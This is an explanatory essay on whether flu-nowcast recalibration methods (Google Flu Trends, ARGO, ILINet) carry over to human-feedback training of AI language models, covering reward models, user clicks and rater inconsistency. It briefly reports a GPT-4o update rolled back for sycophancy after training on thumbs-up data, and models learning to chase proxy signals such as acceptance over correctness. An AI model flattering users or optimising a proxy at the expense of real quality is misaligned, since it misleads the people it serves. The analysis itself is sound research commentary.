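# Whether the recalibration methods of disease surveillance transfer to human feedback for training AI

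## What a flu nowcast and a feedback label each estimate

Nowcasting means estimating a quantity's current value before the official figure comes out. Epidemiologists nowcast flu because clinics take days or weeks to report their patients, while people search for "fever" online the evening they fall ill. Every week of the season, when the official count arrives, the epidemiologists compare their estimate with it and correct their method.

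Companies that train AI language models face a similar problem. They want to know how good a model's answers are, and they have quick signals from paid workers' ratings, choices between two answers, and users' thumbs-up clicks. They use these signals to train the next version. But they never get an official count of answer quality to check the signals against, and the question is how much of the epidemiologists' method works without one.

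Suppose a cheap kitchen scale shows 520 grams when a certified 500-gram weight sits on it. The reading is a *proxy signal*, a fast, inexpensive measurement that stands in for the quantity one cares about. The certified weight is the *reference standard*, the measurement everyone agrees to treat as correct when checking a proxy. One check doesn't settle what correction to make, because the scale may add 20 grams to everything or read 4% high. Weighing a certified kilogram would distinguish the two faults, since the scale would show 1,020 grams in the first case and 1,040 in the second. Springs and batteries age, so the owner has to repeat these checks now and then. *Recalibration* means repeatedly re-estimating the relation between proxy and reference as new reference data come in.

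### Flu: an official figure that arrives late

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu partly by counting symptoms. *Influenza-like illness* (ILI) means a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. About 4,000 clinics and other outpatient providers report their ILI visits and total visits each week through a network called *ILINet*, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. CDC calculates the ILI share of visits in each state, then weights the states by population because, as CMU Delphi's *FluView (ILINet)* explains, some states have more participating providers than their size would warrant. Scripps News' *Flu is spreading across the US. Here's what the CDC is seeing* put the national figure at 4.8% in early December 2026. The baseline, which is roughly the top of the normal range outside flu season, was 2.9%.

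The official number includes people with COVID-19 who see a participating doctor about a fever and a cough, and it leaves out people with flu who stay home, so it is not a count of people with flu. It is also a share of all visits, which means it can rise because people make fewer visits for other reasons. When it jumped at the end of 2025, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* cautioned that part of the rise might come from people skipping routine appointments over the holidays.

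Surveillance data lag actual infections by days to weeks because of incubation, the decision to see a doctor, testing and reporting, according to *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026). *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) describes the publication schedule. A surveillance week ends on a Saturday, and CDC normally publishes the first figure six days later, on the following Friday. Because some providers send their numbers late, the figure isn't final until at least two or three weeks after the week ends, and it is occasionally revised months afterward. Epidemiologists call this revision *backfill*.

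CDC scheduled its first figure for the week ending December 27, 2025, for January 5, nine days after the week ended, because of the New Year holiday. CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season* first listed 206,056 ILI visits out of 2,412,639 total visits for that week. Once reports for the next eight weeks were in, it listed 215,254 out of 2,538,901. ILI visits had grown by about 4.5% and total visits by about 5.2%. Because both counts grew by similar proportions, the weighted percentage rose only from 8.2 to 8.3.

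That was a mild case. Kandula and Shaman found that the gap between first and final figures varies by region, by season and over the course of a season. Sometimes there are no figures. National reporting stopped for nearly two months during the federal government shutdown in the fall of 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ED flu visits rise in children*.

A *nowcast* is an estimate of a quantity's present value, made before the official figure is out. One method is to infer the final figure from incomplete official reports, which is how *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) frames the task. Another is to use a proxy signal from outside the clinics. Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, is the famous example. Its first model estimated the ILI rate from the current frequency of 45 search queries whose frequency had tracked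 ILI rates in the past. It ran automatically, so the estimate for a week was ready when the week ended. According to Kandula and Shaman, this meant that at any given moment it had estimates for at least one more week than ILINet.

Google Flu Trends became known for overestimating flu, but researchers still use online data to track disease. *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* tests models that combine search data with dengue counts, which Brazil's InfoDengue system keeps updating for about ten weeks. *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media* builds a flu index from posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and proposes it as an early warning to supplement hospital reports.

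Google Flu Trends estimated the percentage that ILINet would eventually publish. Google had fitted it to ILINet, so Kandula and Shaman follow the usual practice of grading it against ILINet. They also point out that the two signals are different in kind. ILINet depends on who feels ill enough to see a doctor, while Google Flu Trends depends on who searches online, and nobody knows how that relates to how ill they are. A nowcast could match ILINet every week and still be a poor estimate of how many people have the virus.

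### Human feedback: four steps and no final figure

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. The result reproduces whatever patterns the text had, harmful ones included, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its answers. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant method for the job. The language model in training is the *policy*. The process has four steps:

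1. People compare or rate answers. Each recorded judgment, whether a rating, a comparison or a click, is a *feedback label*.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those labels, so that it can score answers nobody has looked at.
3. Developers train the policy to write answers that get high scores.
4. The new policy goes out to users, and their conversations and reactions become raw material for the next round.

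Coyne also counts four steps, but treats pooling several raters' verdicts as a separate step and stops before release. The list here includes release because the next batch of data comes from it.

Meta has described one such loop in unusual detail. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In step one, paid annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. (Engaging is what Meta wanted from these characters. A company training a medical assistant would ask something else.)

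For step two Nie and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward score therefore has no natural zero and no unit, unlike a percentage of clinic visits. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they tried to use low average scores to find the prompts their model handled badly. The scores weren't comparable across prompts and often reflected things like length.

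In step three, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the company has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them "according to the reward signals", and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. For step four, Meta gave each new version to a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, and compared their engagement over a week with that of users on the old version.

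### Raters' verdicts and users' clicks

Labels from paid raters and from users are rather different evidence. Paid raters follow written guidelines, often compare two answers side by side, and judge every pair, while users see one answer and usually give no feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add by holding a finger on the message. There are so many messages that this was still plenty to train on. They assembled a million examples and raised the share of loved messages among them to 10%. Every other message is labeled zero, whether the user hated it or just read it and moved on.

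Han and colleagues still argue for using hearts, because annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what users want. That seems fair, and they are careful to call the hearts a practical proxy and don't claim to optimize satisfaction itself. Nie and colleagues were warier. They tried five user signals (continuing the chat within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and written comments), found them noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mostly on the paid comparisons. Their final process used only two of these signals, continuing and thumbs up, to help select training examples. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, then rolled the update back within days because the model had become sycophantic.

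Users also leave labels without meaning to judge anything. The code editor Cursor has a feature, Tab, that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company turns these responses directly into a reward, without a reward model. Suppose the feature should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, *p*, is above 25%. Then an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. The reward in actual use is more complicated. The policy learns to target the chance that the programmer presses Tab, which can differ from the chance that the edit is correct, because programmers may accept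 an edit that contains a bug or ignore a correct one that appears at a bad moment.

In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called Cursor's approach unusual, because most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labelers, and released a new model every few months. By March 2026 Cursor was training Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor could ship a new version as often as every five hours.

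### The missing weight

Set side by side, the two systems line up well until the last row.

| Role | Flu surveillance | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What people care about | How much flu is going around | How good the policy's answers are |
| Proxy signal | Search volume, social media posts | Comparisons, ratings, clicks |
| What converts the proxy into an estimate | The nowcasting model | The reward model |
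| Reference standard | ILINet's final percentage, weeks later | None that covers answers in general |

Both signals are attractive because they are fast and abundant. A search-based estimate is ready the day the week ends, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, though a request is not itself a label. Where the labels come from users, the public produces both signals, and does so for its own reasons rather than to measure anything.

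Both estimates also drift. Google revised its flu model in 2009, 2013 and 2014. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on data up to September 2024. It picked the raters' preferred answer 72.5% of the time on comparisons from the same batch, in which annotators judged replies in ready-made conversations. On the next three batches, which ran to late December, its accuracy was between 56% and 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

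Meta responded by retraining on each new batch, which brought accuracy on the newest data back to between 72% and 74%. I think the analogy with disease surveillance most easily misleads here, because this retraining looks like recalibration.

An epidemiologist refits search volume to ILINet, whose data come from clinics and are independent of Google. Meta, by contrast, refitted its reward model to more labels of the same kind. If raters favor long replies or emojis, the new labels will have the same bias, so they can't be used to detect it. Nie and colleagues worried about this and filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or emoji count.

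Meta's case is easier than most, because the goal was engagement and a week-long test on users measures engagement directly. No such test exists for whether a legal explanation was sound or a summary left out the important part. An imperfect reference can still be useful, though. ILINet is a voluntary network that counts symptoms, and its counts fluctuate around Christmas. It works as a reference standard because people agree to use it, new data keep arriving, and it doesn't depend on the proxy it corrects.

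One feedback label corresponds to one search. A flu nowcast only has to get the total right for a region, so differences between individual searchers matter little as long as their mix stays steady, whereas a reward model has to score each answer separately.

Without a certified weight, the owner of the kitchen scale can still check it in four ways, each of which has a counterpart in human feedback and depends on a different assumption. She can weigh a few items on the good scale at the post office, which is roughly what a company does when it pays experts to grade a small sample of answers. She can bake the cake and see whether it rises. She can weigh the same stone every month, which won't tell her what the stone weighs but will show whether the readings creep upward. Or she can borrow three more cheap scales and work out from the pattern of disagreement which ones are off, provided they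 aren't all off in the same way.

In AI training, feedback labels shape the policy that writes the next round of answers. If the labels consistently overrate certain kinds of answers, training on them will make those answers more common, and a correction based on the earlier answers may no longer be accurate.

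## How flu nowcasts are corrected against late official counts

Google's engineers fitted Google Flu Trends to past flu seasons, then went years at a time without updating the fit. Its estimates were badly wrong twice, once too low and once too high. Researchers have since measured how much of the error a weekly correction would have removed.

Google chose the 45 search terms for the first version of Google Flu Trends by comparing the 50 million most common US searches with ILINet's figures from 2003 to 2007, according to Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Google's own account is Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013), in *Google Disease Trends*. The model calculated the chosen terms' combined share of all searches, then used a linear formula to convert that share into the percentage of doctor visits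 for flu-like illness. The formula had one slope for all the terms, so if a single popular term surged for reasons unrelated to flu, the estimate rose too.

### Too low in 2009, too high in 2013

In the spring of 2009, a new H1N1 virus, swine flu, caused a pandemic outside the usual flu season. In New York City's worst week, 14.3% of emergency department visits were for ILI, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%. Olson and colleagues also added up the ILI above expected levels across the whole spring wave. Google's national total was about 3% of ILINet's.

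Yet the national estimates correlated closely with ILINet during those weeks, with an R² of 0.91 out of a possible 1. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of the scale of their changes. If ILI goes from 1% to 2% to 4% and back to 2%, while the estimate goes from 1.0% to 1.1% to 1.3% and back to 1.1%, the correlation is perfect even though the estimate misses most of the rise. An earlier evaluation by Google and CDC had relied on correlations and concluded that the model performed well.

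Google revised the model that September, using the first 20 weeks of pandemic data. The new version put the national spring wave at 94% of ILINet's total, but this is limited evidence of accuracy because Google had fitted the model to those same weeks. For New York City, its estimate of the rise was still only 28% of what emergency departments had recorded.

The revised model ran for almost four years. Copeland and colleagues say they evaluated it after every season and didn't refit it because it was doing well. For the week starting January 13, 2013, it estimated ILI at 10.56% of doctor visits, compared with CDC's figure of 4.52%. Over the whole season, Google's estimate of the rise above baseline was 268% of ILINet's, though the correlation was again high (R² = 0.90).

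### News coverage, search suggestions and a filter built for short spikes

Copeland and colleagues concluded that heavy news coverage of the flu season had prompted worried people to search. They had seen a smaller version of this effect in 2008, when the New York Times printed one of the model's queries and searches for it immediately rose. After that, they were keen to keep the list of queries secret.

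The engineers also had what they called spike detectors, which compared the latest volume of flu queries with its normal variation and removed sharp rises that looked like reactions to news. Most such surges last three to seven days, so the engineers had designed the detectors for short ones. In 2012–13 the searches stayed high for the whole season, and the detectors didn't remove them. A filter designed for longer surges probably wouldn't have helped, because it would still use only search data, and a surge in flu searches that lasts all winter looks just like a bad flu season.

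In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) doubted that news coverage explained the model's overestimates. The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic probably got at least as much coverage, and the 2009 model did relatively well then. The overestimates also started earlier than Google's account implies. The model was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, and it overestimated in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011.

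They suspected that changes to Google's search engine were at least part of the cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who searches for "flu" and then clicks on a suggested search about treatments makes two flu searches instead of one, even though they are no sicker. The two explanations are compatible, and outsiders couldn't test either properly because Google never published its queries.

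An epidemiologist can correct a proxy without knowing why it is wrong, provided she has the official count and the error lasts long enough to measure.

### Subtracting last week's error

Copeland and colleagues list both Google's and CDC's figures for five weeks of that winter, which is enough to try a very crude correction: subtracting the previous week's gap between the two from this week's Google estimate. All figures are percentages of visits.

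| Week starting | CDC | Google | Google minus the previous week's gap | CDC's figure for the previous week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.79 | 6.07 |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| January 13, 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 4.78 | 4.33 |
| January 20, 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 3.37 | 4.52 |

The correction cuts the average miss from 5.2 percentage points to 1.3. It does poorly while the gap is still growing and overshoots once the gap starts to shrink. The last column uses last week's official figure as the estimate for this week, with no search data, and its average miss is only 0.6 points. This works because flu usually changes slowly from week to week. A nowcast that can't beat that estimate isn't worth running, so the estimate is a natural benchmark.

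Refitting once a year would have corrected only part of the error. When Copeland and colleagues retrained the same model on data through 2012, its estimate for the week of January 13 fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which was still far too high. A version that gave each search term its own weight, using a method called elastic net, did better, with an estimate of 5.82%.

Google adopted elastic net for the 2013–14 season and also began damping certain queries when news coverage was heavy. According to Lazer and colleagues, the estimates improved, but the estimated peak was still about 30% too high. The errors persisted from one week to the next, so they were partly predictable. Lazer and colleagues built a regression on Google's current estimate, the CDC figure from two weeks earlier, Google's errors two and three weeks earlier, and the time of year. Over 30 weeks, its average error was 0.085 percentage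 points, compared with 0.211 for Google's estimates alone. Thirty weeks of national data are too few to rule out luck, but across ten regions the improvement was statistically significant.

### ARGO: refitting every week

The table's crude correction treats Google's estimate as a single number to shift up or down. ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data", goes back to the individual search terms and recalculates their weights every week. Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, estimate ILI with this regression:

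$$y_t = \mu + \left(a_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + a_{52}\, y_{t-52}\right) + \left(b_1 S_{1,t} + \dots + b_{100}\, S_{100,t}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the ILI percentage for week $t$, converted to log-odds so that the final estimate stays between 0% and 100%. The constant $\mu$ sets the general level, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of $y_t$ the model doesn't explain.

The first bracket contains the past year of official figures. Each has its own weight, $a_1$ to $a_{52}$, so last week's figure can have a large weight and the figure from 30 weeks ago a weight of zero. Figures from six months or a year back carry information about the season. The second bracket contains 100 search terms. $S_{1,t}$ is the logarithm of the first term's search volume in the current week, $b_1$ is that term's weight, and the other 99 terms follow the same pattern.

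That makes 153 numbers to estimate, counting $\mu$. Yang and colleagues fit them to the most recent 104 weeks, and with more unknowns than data points, ordinary regression has no unique answer. So they choose the weights that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty:

$$\sum_t \left(y_t - \hat{y}_t\right)^2 + \lambda \left( |a_1| + \dots + |a_{52}| + |b_1| + \dots + |b_{100}| \right)$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's estimate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every weight now has a cost in proportion to its size. A search term that barely improves the fit isn't worth its cost, and its weight becomes exactly zero.

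ARGO kept an average of 14 of the 100 terms each week. The candidates for the 2009 estimates included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", which had matched flu well because they are also seasonal. ARGO often gave such terms a weight of zero because the past ILI figures already reflected the seasonal pattern, so the terms added little.

When a new CDC figure comes out, the 104-week window moves forward by one week and ARGO re-estimates every weight. At the start of the 2009 pandemic its estimate was too low, because the previous year's figures suggested that flu season was over. The following week's refit moved some of the weight from past ILI to searches. In the winter of 2012–13 the problem was instead a surge of searches, and the refit shifted weight among the search terms and the past figures. ARGO missed that season's peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Google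 Flu Trends.

Yang and colleagues tested ARGO on past data from March 2009 to July 2015, giving it only the CDC reports for earlier weeks. The table shows each method's root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, divided by the error from repeating last week's official figure. A value above 1 means the method did worse than repeating that figure.

| Method | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
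|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.687 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.216 | 0.773 | 4.451 |
| Google Flu Trends plus the last three CDC figures | 0.912 | 0.580 | 1.279 |
| The last three CDC figures alone | 0.957 | 0.813 | 1.191 |
| Repeating last week's CDC figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In 2012–13, repeating last week's figure gave an error of about 0.5 percentage points. Google's was about 2.2 points and ARGO's was about 0.34.

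The third row shows that adding a little official data may not fix a bad proxy. Yang and colleagues refitted that model every week on the same two-year window, but in 2012–13 it still did worse than repeating last week's figure, and slightly worse than the same model without Google. The regression could change the weight on Google's overall estimate, but it couldn't drop the search terms that had gone wrong. The long window probably hurt too, because many of its weeks came before the worst errors, when Google's estimates deserved more weight.

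The Google-plus-three-figures model beat ARGO during the 2009 pandemic, although Google had fitted its revised estimates to some of those weeks. ARGO's inventors ran the test themselves, using past data.

The model also assumes that search volume in a given week depends only on that week's ILI, which is false when a frightening news story drives up searches. Weekly refitting limits how long the resulting error lasts, but it can't prevent the first bad estimate, because the change in the relation between searches and ILI can't be detected until an official figure arrives.

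### Correcting against a count that is still changing

The official figure is provisional when first published because late reports are added afterward, a process called backfill. The people refitting a model therefore have to use recent counts that will change, and the people grading it have to decide which version of the count to treat as correct.

Most late reports to ILINet arrive fairly soon. For the week ending December 27, 2025, CDC had added about 95% of the ILI visits that were reported late in the two weekly releases after the first. To check whether provisional counts would make ARGO less accurate, Yang and colleagues reran their test with only the versions of CDC's reports that existed at the time, and its accuracy hardly changed.

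Kandula and Shaman argued that critics had held Google to an unfair standard. Most earlier studies compared Google's estimates with the final ILINet figures without measuring how far off ILINet's own first reports had been. Health officials had to act on those first reports because the final figures didn't exist yet. Kandula and Shaman used an archive of old releases to compare both Google's estimates and ILINet's first reports with the final figures, nationally and in ten regions.

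Even without 2012–13, Google's estimates were less accurate than the first official reports, with a mean squared error of 0.364 against 0.143. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.60 and 0.38 percentage points. In 2012–13 alone, the mean squared errors were 5.847 and 0.175. The gap also varied by region. The two errors were nearly equal in the region that includes California, but Google's was more than seven times as large in the Southeast.

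They then corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It had seven inputs: the three latest official figures as they stood at the time, Google's estimates for those three weeks, and Google's estimate for the new week. The trees could learn that when Google's recent estimates had been too high, its new one probably was too.

Again excluding 2012–13, the correction cut Google's mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. The starting figure differs from 0.364 because this test covered fewer seasons. For 2012–13, the paper's abstract reports an 80% cut, but the errors it lists for that season, 5.753 before and 0.617 after, give 89%. By either figure, a standard method with a few weeks of official data would have removed most of the error in Google's worst season.

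Kandula and Shaman also claim that corrected Google was more accurate than ILINet's first reports, but their numbers don't seem to support this. They compare corrected Google's error with an error of 0.301, which appears to come from a forecast made a week ahead and is about twice the 0.143 they give elsewhere for first reports. Corrected Google had a larger error than the first reports in four out of five seasons.

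The corrected Google data did provide an estimate about a week earlier, which helped with forecasting. Adding the data to a model that predicted influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead lowered its mean squared error from 0.761 to 0.605.

### What US flu nowcasting uses now

CDC's flu nowcast in 2025–26 started from emergency department visits, using a method that CDC's *Behind the Model* explains. Hospitals report most visits quickly but not all of them, so the counts for the latest days are always too low. The model uses past reporting to estimate what share of visits has usually been reported after a given delay, then scales up the current count accordingly. If 80% of visits have normally been reported after two days and the count is 400, the estimate is 500.

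The model also compares visits for flu with visits for everything else, so that a hospital dropping out of the system doesn't look like a fall in flu. CDC then uses the nowcast and a two-week forecast to estimate whether infections are growing. Between 2022 and 2026 it used a program called EpiNow2, which treated each state separately. In June 2026 it switched to a model that estimates local areas together, so that estimates for places with little data can also use data from neighboring areas. CDC checks the predictions against the final visit counts.

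In this system the proxy is an early, incomplete version of the reference. News coverage can't make the two diverge, as it may have with searches, because a worried person who goes to the emergency department is counted in both. But comparing them can't show whether visits still track infections. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, updated in November 2026, says the estimates can be too high or too low if the share of infections leading to an emergency visit changes abruptly.

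CDC also collects forecasts from outside teams through a project called FluSight. The teams mainly forecast the number of hospital patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, a more direct measure of flu than a count of fevers and coughs. According to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), 29 groups, including one from Google, contributed 37 forecasts that week, and CDC combined them into one. The combined forecast for the week ending February 28, less than three weeks away, ranged from 4,100 to 24,000 admissions. CDC noted that in 26 states, including California, Texas and New York, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week, which could make the forecasts less reliable. According to CDC's *flu forecasting* (2026), CDC also publishes weekly forecasts of flu's share of emergency department visits and evaluates the forecasts at the end of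 each season.

### Five conditions

The methods differ a good deal, but correcting a search-based nowcast against ILINet relies on the same five conditions each time.

1. People agree on the reference. Google's engineers and their critics argued about why the 2013 estimates were too high, but all of them took CDC's figure as the right answer, even though ILINet is itself a proxy for infections. Without that agreement, Google could have replied that its searches were picking up sick people who never saw a doctor.

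2. The reference arrives on a known delay. ARGO can refit every week because CDC normally publishes every week, and Kandula and Shaman could grade first reports because they knew roughly when the figures would stop changing. If the delay were unpredictable, a low count might mean little flu or merely late paperwork.

3. The reference covers every period, including the strange ones. ILINet kept counting through the spring of 2009, which is how Google found out that its model had failed and got the data to fix it. During the 2025 government shutdown, PopHIVE (2025), in *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?*, turned to Google searches and electronic health records, but while the shutdown lasted nobody could check the searches against new ILINet figures. CDC filled in the missing weeks afterward. Its hospital data have a more lasting gap. CDC's charts leave out May through October 2024,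 when hospitals didn't have to report.

4. Someone produces the reference independently of the proxy. Clinics count fevers and coughs without looking at search volume, so a change to Google's search page can't distort both in the same way. The independence isn't complete, since a flu scare may send people to the doctor as well as to Google, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that clinic data can be biased when public concern is high. To the extent that a scare inflates both figures equally, comparing them won't reveal it.

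5. The estimate doesn't move the reference. Copeland and colleagues say that health officials use flu predictions to plan vaccine stocks and public messages, so a high estimate could eventually change how many people fall ill or see a doctor. Within a week or two the effect is probably small. Google's product changes may well have altered what people typed, but they gave nobody a fever, and so ILINet could still expose the error.

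## What a feedback label measures, and whether it has a right answer

The first of the five conditions for correcting a nowcast was a reference that everyone accepts. Whether a feedback label can have one depends on what the company wanted from the rater. If she approves a chatbot's answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a pharmacist can prove that she made a mistake, but nobody can prove that she was wrong to approve the answer's cheerful tone.

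### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play, often without anyone having decided which.

The first is *extension*. The designers know what they want but can't read a million answers, so raters try to give the verdict the designers would have given. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the developers less than 75% of the time. The reference standard is the designers' own verdict, so a rater who disagrees with the designers is wrong by definition. The company can get more of these verdicts at any time by having designers grade some answers.

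In the second role, raters provide *evidence*, because they know something the designers don't. If that is a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, the fact is the reference standard. If it is what a population thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive, the reference standard is a representative survey. A person who says in a survey that the joke offended her isn't mistaken, but an estimate that it offends 20% of people is mistaken if it offends 60%.

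The third role is *authority*, in which raters decide the matter. Coyne thinks this suits political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. A randomly chosen, representative group would act like a small legislature, and its verdict would count because of who its members are. As with an election, there is no reference standard for such a verdict. Officials can recount the votes to check the total, but the voters weren't trying to estimate an independent true result.

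| Role | Example | Reference standard | What it means if raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | The designers' verdict | Someone has misread the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | The fact | Someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a population | Is it offensive to repeat this lyric? | A representative survey | Opinion may really be divided |
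| Authority | Should the model take a political stance? | None | The vote was split |

Companies often check labels by measuring how much raters agree. Coyne argues that this makes sense for the first two rows only. Dropping raters who keep disagreeing with the majority may improve a set of labels about doses, but it will spoil a survey. (Latent class models, which estimate raters' error rates from their pattern of agreement, likewise assume that there is a right label to find.)

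Researchers usually vet a judge, a model that scores answers in place of a person, by merging several people's ratings of each answer into one "gold" label and picking the judge that matches those labels most often. This is the wrong standard when answers are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle. In those cases it can select a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than one chosen by other methods, according to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains judges to predict the whole spread of human opinion, which fits the survey row.

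Many labels fit more than one row. InstructGPT's instructions told raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could reasonably take that as a question about company policy, her own opinion or the community's standards. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why raters agree so little. The proposed remedy is to ask about accuracy, tone and offensiveness separately, with raters and checks suited to each. That would also help with recalibration, since a company could correct the accuracy labels against facts even if it had nothing to correct the tone labels against. The company can't do this with a thumbs-up, which combines all of the user's judgments into one click.

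### Labels with no stable preference behind them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often don't have the opinions their labels are supposed to record. It draws on two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A *non-attitude* is an answer that someone with no opinion gives because a question requires one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave close to random answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions months apart. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing.

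Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two existing datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people recruited online rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (most harmful).

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. That percentage is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers to identical prompts, and a rater may have good reasons to score different answers differently.

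The clearest evidence comes from 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They found that inconsistent ratings of small talk were always non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to classify the cases, which largely guaranteed this result.

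Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the comparison for that dataset used three pairs of prompts judged to ask for the same thing in different words. On those pairs, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two prompts that both asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power by manipulating its boron while bypassing the safety systems.

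For recalibration, shifts in the average score matter more than shifts by individual raters. On a pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49 because moves in opposite directions canceled out. On the reactor pair, 24% moved that much, and the averages were 80 and 65. Collecting more labels evens out individual shifts that cancel, just as a flu nowcast can ignore the quirks of individual searchers. It would not remove the shift in the reactor averages, because the extra raters would react to the wording too. The evidence is thin, since there were only three pairs and one researcher decided that they were equivalent. Still, it suggests that a survey can serve as a reference standard only if the wording of the question is kept the same.

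Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. To identify these raters, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

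Each random set has as many prompts as the theme. If a rater's scores within a theme have a variance of 400 and her scores within the random sets have an average variance of 800, her ratio is 0.5, which counts as consistent. A ratio near 1 means her scores vary about as much within the theme as they do across prompts picked at random.

Li and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Leaving out the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that much. For the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the line between harmless and harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The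 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Leaving out the inconsistent raters would then change the verdict on about 11% of prompts. The share would probably be lower for ordinary prompts, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of theirs from the middle of the harm scale.

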